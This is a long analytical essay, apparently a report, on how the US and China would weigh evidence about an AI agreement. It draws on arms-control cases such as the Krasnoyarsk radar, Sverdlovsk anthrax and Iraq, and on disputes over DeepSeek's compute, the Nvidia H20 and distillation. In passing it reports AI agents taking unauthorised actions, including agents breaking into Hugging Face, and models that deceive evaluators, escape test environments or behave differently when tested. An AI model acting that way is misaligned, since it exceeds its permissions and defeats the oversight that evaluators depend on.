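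### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Distrust proved justified in the case of a Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 severely limited defences against nuclear missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland might help direct a defence of the whole country. Large radars take years to build, so negotiators expected their construction to reveal a violation early.

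*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the Soviet radar that American intelligence found near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983. The radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, and its receiver building would eventually stand 270 feet tall. Analysts estimated that construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so even a building this large had gone unnoticed for a year or more.

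Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But its face pointed towards the horizon rather than upwards, and even critics of the Reagan administration found the explanation unconvincing. American agencies all agreed that the radar broke the treaty. In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle it unconditionally, and a month later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it a "clear violation".

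US officials disagreed about the radar's purpose. The CIA concluded in 1986 that it was mainly for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles, closing the last gap in Soviet early warning. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing interceptors in battle, and the administration told Congress that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were not persuaded by the claim about a nationwide defence.

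Former Soviet officials have since said that the radar was for early warning. They say that building it lawfully at Norilsk, in the far north, would have required expensive construction on permafrost, and that they expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. These officials have an interest in offering an innocent explanation, and Koch and colleagues think the true reasons will probably never be known. The physical evidence established the violation, but people interpreted its significance largely according to their views of Soviet aims.

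Better access would not have settled that argument. Members of Congress visited the unfinished radar in 1987 and concluded that it was poorly suited to both tracking space objects and directing a battle. They also argued that it was too incomplete to count as a violation yet. Koch and colleagues reject that interpretation because the rule was meant to catch such radars before they worked. An inspector at an unfinished data centre might face a similar dispute if everyone agreed on the number of chips but not on whether preparing for a forbidden training run was itself forbidden.

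The official finding did not determine the American response either. In March 1987 the Reagan administration called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles nine months later, while the radar was still standing.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and "yellow rain"

Distrust of the Soviet Union was also justified in the case of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned their development but provided for no inspections. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that a nearby military laboratory had released anthrax into the air, which would mean the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

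Outsiders had little evidence about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk except émigrés' accounts and what Soviet officials told them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s, thought the official explanation, that people had eaten contaminated meat, was plausible. But two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept autopsy tissue that showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that traced where the victims had been, and in 1994 it reported that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

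By then Western governments knew that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme far larger than they had imagined, because Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, had described it. In this case the people who trusted Moscow were wrong, because the Soviet government controlled nearly all of the evidence. Better analysis of the official account could not have fixed that. The decisive information came from a defector and from two doctors who had hidden what they knew.

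In September 1981, while the argument over Sverdlovsk continued, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. An American laboratory had found the poisons on a leaf and twig from Cambodia. Officials who already believed that the Soviet Union was breaking one weapons ban saw the testimony and the laboratory result as supporting each other.

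Neither the laboratory result nor the refugee testimony held up well. British and US Army laboratories tested more samples and did not confirm the result, and American investigators who returned to question refugees found inconsistencies in their accounts. Scientists also noticed that the yellow spots were full of pollen. Meselson and colleagues showed that the spots matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms and can produce a shower of yellow drops. The United States never withdrew the charge, and a few researchers still defend it, but most scientists who have studied the samples regard the yellow rain itself as natural.

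The first error seems to have come from the laboratory tests, since the accusation relied on a few results that others could not repeat. Prior beliefs about Moscow then made weak evidence look strong, and once Haig had made the accusation publicly, withdrawing it would have been embarrassing. While the dispute was still open, SIPRI predicted that even conclusive proof of a natural cause would not undo all the political damage, because an accusation leaves lasting suspicion among people who already presume guilt.

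Meselson was largely right about yellow rain and wrong at first about Sverdlovsk. American officials had the opposite record. Each may have applied the same view of the Soviet Union to both cases, and that view happened to fit only one of them. A single case is therefore a poor test of how well they weighed evidence.

### Empty searches in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had satellite images of suspicious activity, intercepted conversations, reports from defectors and records of Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for enriching uranium. UN inspectors returned in November and carried out hundreds of inspections before leaving in March 2003. They found some prohibited missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks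 of chemical or biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, reported no sign that the nuclear programme had resumed.

Some American officials interpreted the lack of discoveries as a sign of concealment. In January 2003 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suggested that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. This suspicion had a precedent, because Iraq had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted much more around the time that Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, defected. Koch and colleagues point out that the head of the atomic agency stressed Iraq's compliance, while the heads of the other inspection teams stressed its failures.

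Given that history, an official could reasonably have remained suspicious, but not become more suspicious because the searches found nothing. Suppose the official was 95 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons and thought that, if it did, the inspectors had an even chance of finding them by March. Finding nothing should have lowered the estimate to about 90 per cent, and lower still if the inspectors had searched the places where intelligence agencies expected to find weapons. They did search many such places. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, later said that the inspectors had found something at only three of these sites, and that none of it was connected with weapons of mass destruction.

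After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still be armed, which helps explain why he did not remove every doubt. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. It criticised analysts for assuming from the start that Iraq was armed and, in effect, requiring proof that it was not.

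Prior assumptions caused much of the harm, but some of the evidence was also false. A defector code-named Curveball, the main source for claims about mobile biological laboratories, had invented his account. People still disagree about whether politics distorted the judgement. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, but its remit did not cover how political leaders used those conclusions to make the case for war.

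If an AI agreement led to a long search for hidden chips, officials could guard against the same mistake by listing beforehand where the chips would be if their suspicions were correct.

### The sceptics' reading of the record

Dodge (2026) draws a different lesson from history in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. Dodge argues that democracies keep their agreements while authoritarian rivals break any that become inconvenient, and that democratic leaders are then slow to admit a violation because doing so would embarrass a government that had praised the agreement and might require it to spend more on defence.

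In one of Dodge's examples, Germany declared that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, which a naval treaty with Britain allowed, but the ship displaced 41,700. Thomas Phillips, a British naval planner who had helped to negotiate the treaty, said that the principal safeguard against such violations was the good faith of the signatories. The Admiralty rejected its own intelligence service's higher estimates and did not fully accept the truth until 17 months after the *Bismarck* sank. The Admiralty's error was the reverse of the one over yellow rain, because the unwelcome news in this case was that the other side had cheated.

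Dodge argues most persuasively that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. In the first years after the First World War, the Allies could inspect almost anywhere in Germany but still failed to enforce its disarmament. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, repeated the charge for years, and withdrew in 2019 without persuading Russia to comply. Dodge concludes that technical improvements to verification cannot solve a political problem, and blames people who ignore violations to protect agreements. Gallagher would agree that the problem is political, but attributes much of it to people who use verification to block agreements.

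Koch and colleagues, who wrote for the same institute, reach similar conclusions from four cases: Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. They advise governments to "verify but still don't trust". Dodge attributes the Soviet admission about Krasnoyarsk almost entirely to political change in Moscow, but Koch and colleagues think Gorbachev's desire for better relations and Washington's refusal to compromise both contributed. If they are right, a firm response to a well-supported finding can sometimes restore compliance.

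The broader claim about authoritarian states has good counterarguments. SIPRI argues that tight control over information does not show that a government breaks its promises, and that such a government may find it easier to make its own officials comply. Koch and colleagues' own cases include a democracy, the Weimar Republic, which systematically violated the disarmament terms that Germany had accepted in 1919. They attribute the violations to Germany having accepted the terms under duress, and duress may predict cheating better than the type of government does.

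A treaty can limit weapons even if one side violates it, so whether it was ever broken is not enough to judge whether it failed. While the Krasnoyarsk radar stood in breach of the missile-defence treaty, the Soviet Union still had only the one defence of 100 launchers around Moscow that the treaty allowed. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia later violated, had led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection by 1991.

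Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call their cases "a skewed sample", because all four involve violations. They answer that agreements that were never violated are rare. But they also chose only cases with undisputed violations, which excludes accusations that turned out to be false. Their cases therefore cannot show how often suspicion misleads. Studying only yellow rain and Soviet test yields would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that accusations of cheating are usually wrong.

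Suppose governments make 1,000 judgements about compliance, and the rival is cheating in 50 of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations and raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time would produce 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so any one alarm would have roughly an even chance of being true. The monitor would also produce about 900 correct clean reports, which few historians would write about, and miss five violations, some of which might never come to light. An official who had read only about the 45 proven violations, where the suspicious were right, or only about the 48 false accusations, where they were wrong, would be badly prepared to judge the next alarm.

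## How Washington and Beijing treat evidence about each other's AI

Officials in the United States and China already judge claims about each other's AI, although no agreement yet requires them to. Since 2025 the two sides have disagreed about how much compute a Chinese company used, whether an American chip had a hidden off switch, and whether Chinese companies copied American models. Unlike most of the experiments and historical cases, these disputes concern AI. But none was about compliance with an agreement, so they are only a partial guide to how either government would receive an inspection report.

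### American views on verifying AI limits

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, is the best-known American sceptic. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with Cold War arms control, telling Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is influential but no longer runs White House AI policy. He stepped down as the president's AI "czar" in May and now co-chairs a council of scientific advisers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

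Distrust is normally a reason to want verification, so Sacks's case against an agreement depends on the second half of his remark. He gave no technical reason for it in the comments the Associated Press quotes. Nobody could verify a limit on Chinese training runs today, but Scher and Thiergart thought several methods could be in use within a year if governments made an enormous effort. Sacks did not say why such an effort would fail.

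Sacks had been more open to limited cooperation in May. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said it was worthwhile to explore common interests with China, such as keeping AI away from "rogue actors", and cited the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a success. That understanding has no verification either. He may accept an unverified promise when he thinks both sides would want to keep it anyway.

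Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that Chinese willingness to cooperate could either change Bessent's mind or show that his conclusion never depended on China.

In her history of broken treaties, Michaela Dodge blames weak enforcement more than weak monitoring. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), she and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also think inspection would fail on technical grounds, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and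 an inspector counting equipment could not tell which it was doing.

This objection is strong against rules about how people use AI but weaker against a cap on training, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Dodge and Hochberg reply that chip use, trained models and engineering talent are unsuited to inspections or ceilings, but they do not discuss the methods engineers have proposed for checking them.

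Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and access to cloud computing. That policy also depends on knowing where chips go, and they describe how badly it works now. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls slow China even when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that China evaded would bind only the United States. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that China would cheat, which is the point in dispute.

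Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with Bessent about China's motives, saying that China strongly favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat, while Bessent and Sacks say that China will not slow down at all. An official who accepted both arguments would reason about Beijing much as Dulles did about Moscow, treating interest in an agreement as a trick and refusal as hostility, so nothing Beijing said could count in its favour.

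### The American case for building the tools

Supporters of an agreement mostly accept that the means of verifying one do not exist yet. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", stating that the world lacks the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text and reports 1,224 signatures as of the next day.

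The employees and Sacks roughly agree on the present state of verification. They disagree about whether anyone can improve it, and a demonstration might settle that better than more argument. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted work on "credible, verifiable international coordination" to begin at once, even if nobody ever uses it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, likewise recommends in a report that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

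OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. Still, the signatories were a small minority of the workforce. By one count on the first day, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

Dario Amodei, who signed, set out a plan two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It treats independent evaluators inside AI companies as the main way to make promises about pacing verifiable, and compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The plan's last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, and Amodei warns that verifying their compliance would be hard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this step as seeking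 coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing concentrated on the export controls.

### How Beijing read the slowdown call

Two days after Amodei's first essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's description of China as a threat and took no position on any method of pacing. If so, Sacks went beyond the public evidence when he said, a day or so later, that China had "already rejected" slowing down.

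State media were harsher, with the Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The Insider reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the same weekend accusing certain countries of invoking national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology.

Chinese readers could reach this conclusion without distrusting Amodei, because much of it is in his essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei's requests to Washington, which include refusing to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and cracking down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. An opinion article in The Brussels Times adds that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the Americans still led, just as China's faster growth in electricity generation was becoming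 an advantage. Beijing could therefore accept Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI and still refuse his terms.

Other Chinese criticism targeted the people making the proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the state-run China Daily, which attributed the call for a slowdown to fear of Chinese competition and a wish to keep investors enthusiastic. Those motives may be real, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or whether a limit can be verified. China Daily also supported practical cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone.

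No American official has proposed a slowdown without chip controls, so we don't know how Beijing would respond to one. The employees' letter comes closest, since it does not mention chips or an American lead, but its signatories had no power to negotiate.

Amodei was selective about evidence too. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his claim that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. There is some evidence that they are concerned, since a Chinese standards committee has published a safety framework that covers models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments. But Zhao points out that the framework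 is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to observe training. American precautions also failed to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

### Chinese demands for proof

Some Chinese commentators, in turn, asked the United States for evidence. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state television, argued that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. The Center for American Progress describes what appears to be the same post as suggesting third-party audits of companies such as Anthropic and urging both sides to separate real security threats from technological competition.

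The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the demand for rules that bind its companies. It cites state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. This assessment seems generous, since the audits are more than a year away and the federal government had not published a framework for testing models. A Chinese official could reasonably want to see an audit report before accepting that audits work.

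Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing comes closest to answering Sacks directly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that it is a mistake to try to rebuild trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control used seismometers, satellites and inspectors so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. Dong proposes tests that outsiders can repeat, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs that show an event occurred without exposing a model's inner workings. Dong acknowledges that these methods are limited because models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

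Dong also describes how each capital discounts the other's evidence. Beijing sees safety evaluations built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. The article has its own gap, since it opens with a British institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models but cites no comparable test of a Chinese model.

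Few of these people could make commitments on behalf of a government. Most of them have not said what would change their minds, so the last column of the table is an inference from their arguments.

| Who | Speaks for a government? | Evidence that might change their position |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Yes | A Chinese offer to pause, with access to check it |
| Sacks | Advises the president, but does not run policy | A trial in which inspectors found chips that a skilled team had hidden |
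| Dodge and Hochberg | No | Possibly none short of a change of regime in China |
| Amodei and the employees | No, they speak for companies or themselves | Repeated failure to build verification tools that work |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Yes | An American proposal without limits on chip sales |
| Global Times and China Daily | State-run, but do not make policy | The same, if the government changed its line |
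| Yuyuantantian | Linked to state television, so perhaps a signal | Published audits of American companies |
| Dong | No | Evidence that models can reliably defeat repeated tests |

### DeepSeek's training figures

People's general positions show what they expect of evidence, while disputes over particular evidence show how they treat it. In judging these disputes, it helps to ask whether people responded to the content of the evidence or to its source, and whether they would have accepted the same evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

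In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its model V3. The company said it had trained V3 for 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.576 million, which DeepSeek said excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. Many news reports gave R1's cost as about $6 million and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value.

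Anyone could test the compute figure against published facts. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to process a piece of text) for each piece of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. An H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ in ordinary use, and the H800 calculates about as fast, so DeepSeek's claim was plausible for a well-engineered training run.

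Several prominent Americans dismissed the claim anyway. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, called the $5 million figure bogus and said a Chinese hedge fund was promoting it to slow investment in American companies. A hedge fund does own DeepSeek, but Luckey was objecting to the source of the figure. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of American export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its count included several chip models of the same generation, some of which China could buy legally.

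Even if Wang was right, DeepSeek's training figure could still be true, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Baker and colleagues treat whether declared training was reported accurately and whether there are undeclared chips as separate questions. People who rejected DeepSeek's figure because they suspected it had hidden chips were treating these as one question.

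Sacks, then newly appointed to the White House, called the figure highly misleading because it left out equipment and research and at best described the final training run. That was correct, and DeepSeek had said much the same. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested", according to OODA Loop. He considered this in line with the existing trend of falling costs.

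| Figure | What it covers | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | The final training of V3, at an assumed rent | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, at the same rent | DeepSeek, September 2025 |
| Well over $500 million | Chips bought over the company's whole history | SemiAnalysis, an outside estimate, January 2025 |

The $294,000 figure comes from a paper on R1 that DeepSeek published in *Nature* after review by eight outside experts. It covers 147,000 chip-hours, most of them on 512 H800s. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which are older, slower Nvidia chips, and had used them for preparatory work. Peer review made the description of the method more credible, but the reviewers did not visit the data centre or count the chips. In June 2025, an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained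 large numbers of H100s despite the export controls, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published its evidence. The stated training compute is therefore plausible, the total cost was far higher than $6 million, and the number and origin of DeepSeek's chips remain uncertain.

Luckey's remark fails the first test, since he attacked the company's motives and did not address its arithmetic. The second is harder to apply, because nobody knows what he would have said about a Chinese report of high costs. Amodei did look at the content, but he might have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence showed. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that DeepSeek's success made controls on chip sales even more important. If the company had failed, supporters could have said that the controls were working. Both arguments can be sound, since the first is about how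 much is at stake and the second is about how well the controls work. But when either result can be used to support a policy, someone's support for it is a poor test of how they read the evidence.

American analysts believe some Chinese statements. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, never money. His statement supports the case for export controls. Admissions of weakness are often more credible than boasts, which is a good reason to believe Liang, but a company that wants the controls lifted also has a reason to complain about them. Without knowing how the same analyst judged a Chinese statement that weakened the case for controls, readers cannot tell whether Liang's was accepted selectively.

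### Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor security risks. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for location tracking in advanced chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature.

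Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control. The denial was weak evidence, because Nvidia would have issued it whether or not a backdoor existed. In a post the following week, its chief security officer wrote that such features would help hackers. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked for convincing proof of security but did not say what proof it would accept. Yuyuantantian called the chip neither advanced nor safe, and told readers that buyers could choose something else.

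The suspicion had some basis. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would have required advanced chips to report their location, and the White House's AI plan in July recommended exploring the idea, though both proposals concerned future chips. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The report showed that the US government was prepared to track this kind of equipment without telling the buyer, but it did not show that the H20 had a hidden function, because the devices were in the servers or their packaging rather than in the chips.

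China's regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down, although Chinese engineers had plenty of the chips to examine. Suppose an official thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the chip had a hidden function, and that an examination would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the function if it existed. If the examination found nothing, the official's estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. But outsiders do not know whether anyone examined the chips this way, and an intelligence agency that had discovered a backdoor might not disclose it.

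It is also unclear whether security was the main concern. The *Financial Times* reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had offended Chinese officials by saying that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The regulator's suspicions, the insult and industrial policy were all reasons to buy fewer H20s, so China's conduct cannot show how strongly officials believed that the chips had a backdoor.

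The American and Chinese governments have each wanted proof of safety when their country was the buyer and proof of guilt when it was the seller. For years, the United States has restricted network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei partly because Beijing might use it for spying, and China has complained that Washington never produced proof. But China asked Nvidia to prove that its H20 chip was safe. This is some of the clearest evidence in the AI disputes that a government's standard of proof depends on whose equipment is under suspicion. It may still be reasonable for a buyer to be stricter, because a hidden switch in a national network could do enormous damage and another supplier may be available.

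H20 sales suffered quickly as Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. In September regulators reportedly banned purchases of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, saying that Chinese processors were now as good. According to Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, Sacks took this explanation at face value and concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips".

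According to the article, Sacks had been fooled before trade talks. Huawei had promised a system with more than 520,000 new chips, but SemiAnalysis expected China's main maker of high-speed memory to produce enough the following year for only about 300,000 chips of an earlier model. This argument concerns whether Huawei could do what it said, while Sacks was relying partly on how China had acted. Banning chip imports would hurt China if its companies badly needed them, though few had apparently wanted that particular chip.

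Sacks's responses in 2025 fit a pattern of selective acceptance. He doubted the DeepSeek figure, which seemed to make American spending look wasteful, then believed other Chinese claims that supported selling more American chips. However, his criticism of the DeepSeek figure was accurate, and two cases are too few to establish the pattern.

The dispute has made monitoring through chips harder to negotiate. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could help a data centre's owner see where its chips were, and repeated that there was no remote off switch. A Chinese official could see the location checks that Avellar and Grunewald favour as the backdoor the regulator had warned about. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea of "compute governance", or managing AI through its computing power. Chinese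 officials have therefore encountered proposals to monitor compute mainly as part of an effort to deny it to them.

Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would not solve the problem, because American officials would then have to decide whether to believe records from a chip designed by a company they already suspect.

### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through *distillation*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. The agencies called the efforts "aggressive, malicious". China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless, that many AI companies used distillation and that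 the United States wanted a monopoly.

One of these defences denies the charge, and the other suggests that the conduct would be acceptable even if it took place. They are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies used a normal technique on models they were allowed to use. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July. But the dispute is about whether the companies used false accounts and broke the terms on which American developers sell access, which they could have done even if distillation is common.

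The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the accusation. In February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. Anthropic traced the accounts using data that it holds itself, such as internet addresses, so outsiders cannot check that the accounts belonged to the companies.

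The numbers are also not enough to establish how much the copying helped. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples in one stage of training R1, so 150,000 good answers could be valuable at that stage, but they would be a negligible part of the trillions of pieces of text that a model first learns from. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

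Some other evidence of distillation is much weaker than account records. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes described itself as ChatGPT. A model could learn to do this from ordinary web pages, because text written by ChatGPT is all over the internet, but many people took it as proof of copying. When reviewers for *Nature* raised the question, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though its web data probably contained some. Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless write that DeepSeek was "almost certainly" trained on Western models' output. In the same passage they repeat the figure of under $6 million without mentioning what it left out. They say that Claude wrote most of that part of the article and that they then edited it, so the passage is uncertain evidence of how they themselves weigh Chinese claims.

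Hidden chips and copying are also rival explanations for DeepSeek's success. Both could be true, but if DeepSeek copied its way to a good model, it had less need for a secret stock of 50,000 powerful chips. Someone who becomes more confident that it copied should therefore usually become a little less confident that hidden chips explain its performance. It would be a warning sign if confidence in every accusation rose together.

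The two tests give a mixed result. The Chinese ministry questioned Washington's motives and did not publicly address the account records, which suggests that it was responding to the source. The public record does not show whether Chinese officials examined the evidence privately or asked to. American agencies may have had better evidence than they could publish without revealing how they obtained it. There has been no clear case of a Chinese company accusing an American one based on its own customer records, so nobody can tell whether Washington would have believed it. Washington probably would have asked for an independent review of the data.

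In the United States, Shultz considers distillation a commercial concern rather than a security threat, and points out that other developers use it too. On that view, the accusation is weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep an agreement, because the companies broke another company's terms of service, not a promise by their government. The agencies' advisory concerned Chinese AI developers, but the Associated Press summarised it as an accusation against "China". Dong similarly treats American companies' safety standards as an instrument of American policy. Some people in both countries already attribute the conduct of the other country's companies to its government, and they would probably do the same with an undeclared training run.

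## What can make evidence acceptable to a distrustful rival

American and Chinese officials are unlikely to trust each other when they have to judge each other's compliance, so most proposals aim to make evidence believable without trust. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries' report on how to verify that a country has dismantled nuclear warheads, distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they could detect cheating.

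Most of the remedies below are meant to raise confidence. Nearly all practical experience with them comes from nuclear arms control, and the AI versions are still proposals or small pilots.

### Evidence from one's own instruments

A state that collects its own evidence doesn't have to worry that its rival forged it. During the Cold War, the United States paid for NORSAR, a large group of seismometers in Norway, to detect Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a comparison made after the Cold War with American and Soviet test records showed that NORSAR had recorded every test.

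Officials who rely on their own instruments still have to trust their own analysts. American scientists had good seismic recordings of Soviet underground nuclear tests but overestimated their explosive yields for years because they used a formula based on tests in Nevada, where the geology is different.

The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the owner's help. Evidence gathered this way might satisfy officials who trust only their own agencies. But satellites and spies reveal more about where chips are than about how they are used, and a government that keeps its sources secret cannot show the evidence to its allies or its own public.

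### Several independent sources

Using several sources of evidence makes forgery harder, because the rival would have to falsify all of them consistently. Norway and Britain recommend giving inspectors enough background detail that the host's declaration is the only plausible explanation for what they see. Even routine details, such as emergency procedures, can help inspectors learn how a site normally works and so notice when something is out of place.

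However, more sources produce more false alarms. Suppose an inspectorate uses five independent methods, each of which catches 60 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how the results depend on the number of alarms the inspectorate requires before it reports a violation.

| Alarms required | Chance of accusing a complying rival | Chance of catching a cheating rival |
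|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 99% |
| Two of five | 2% | 91% |
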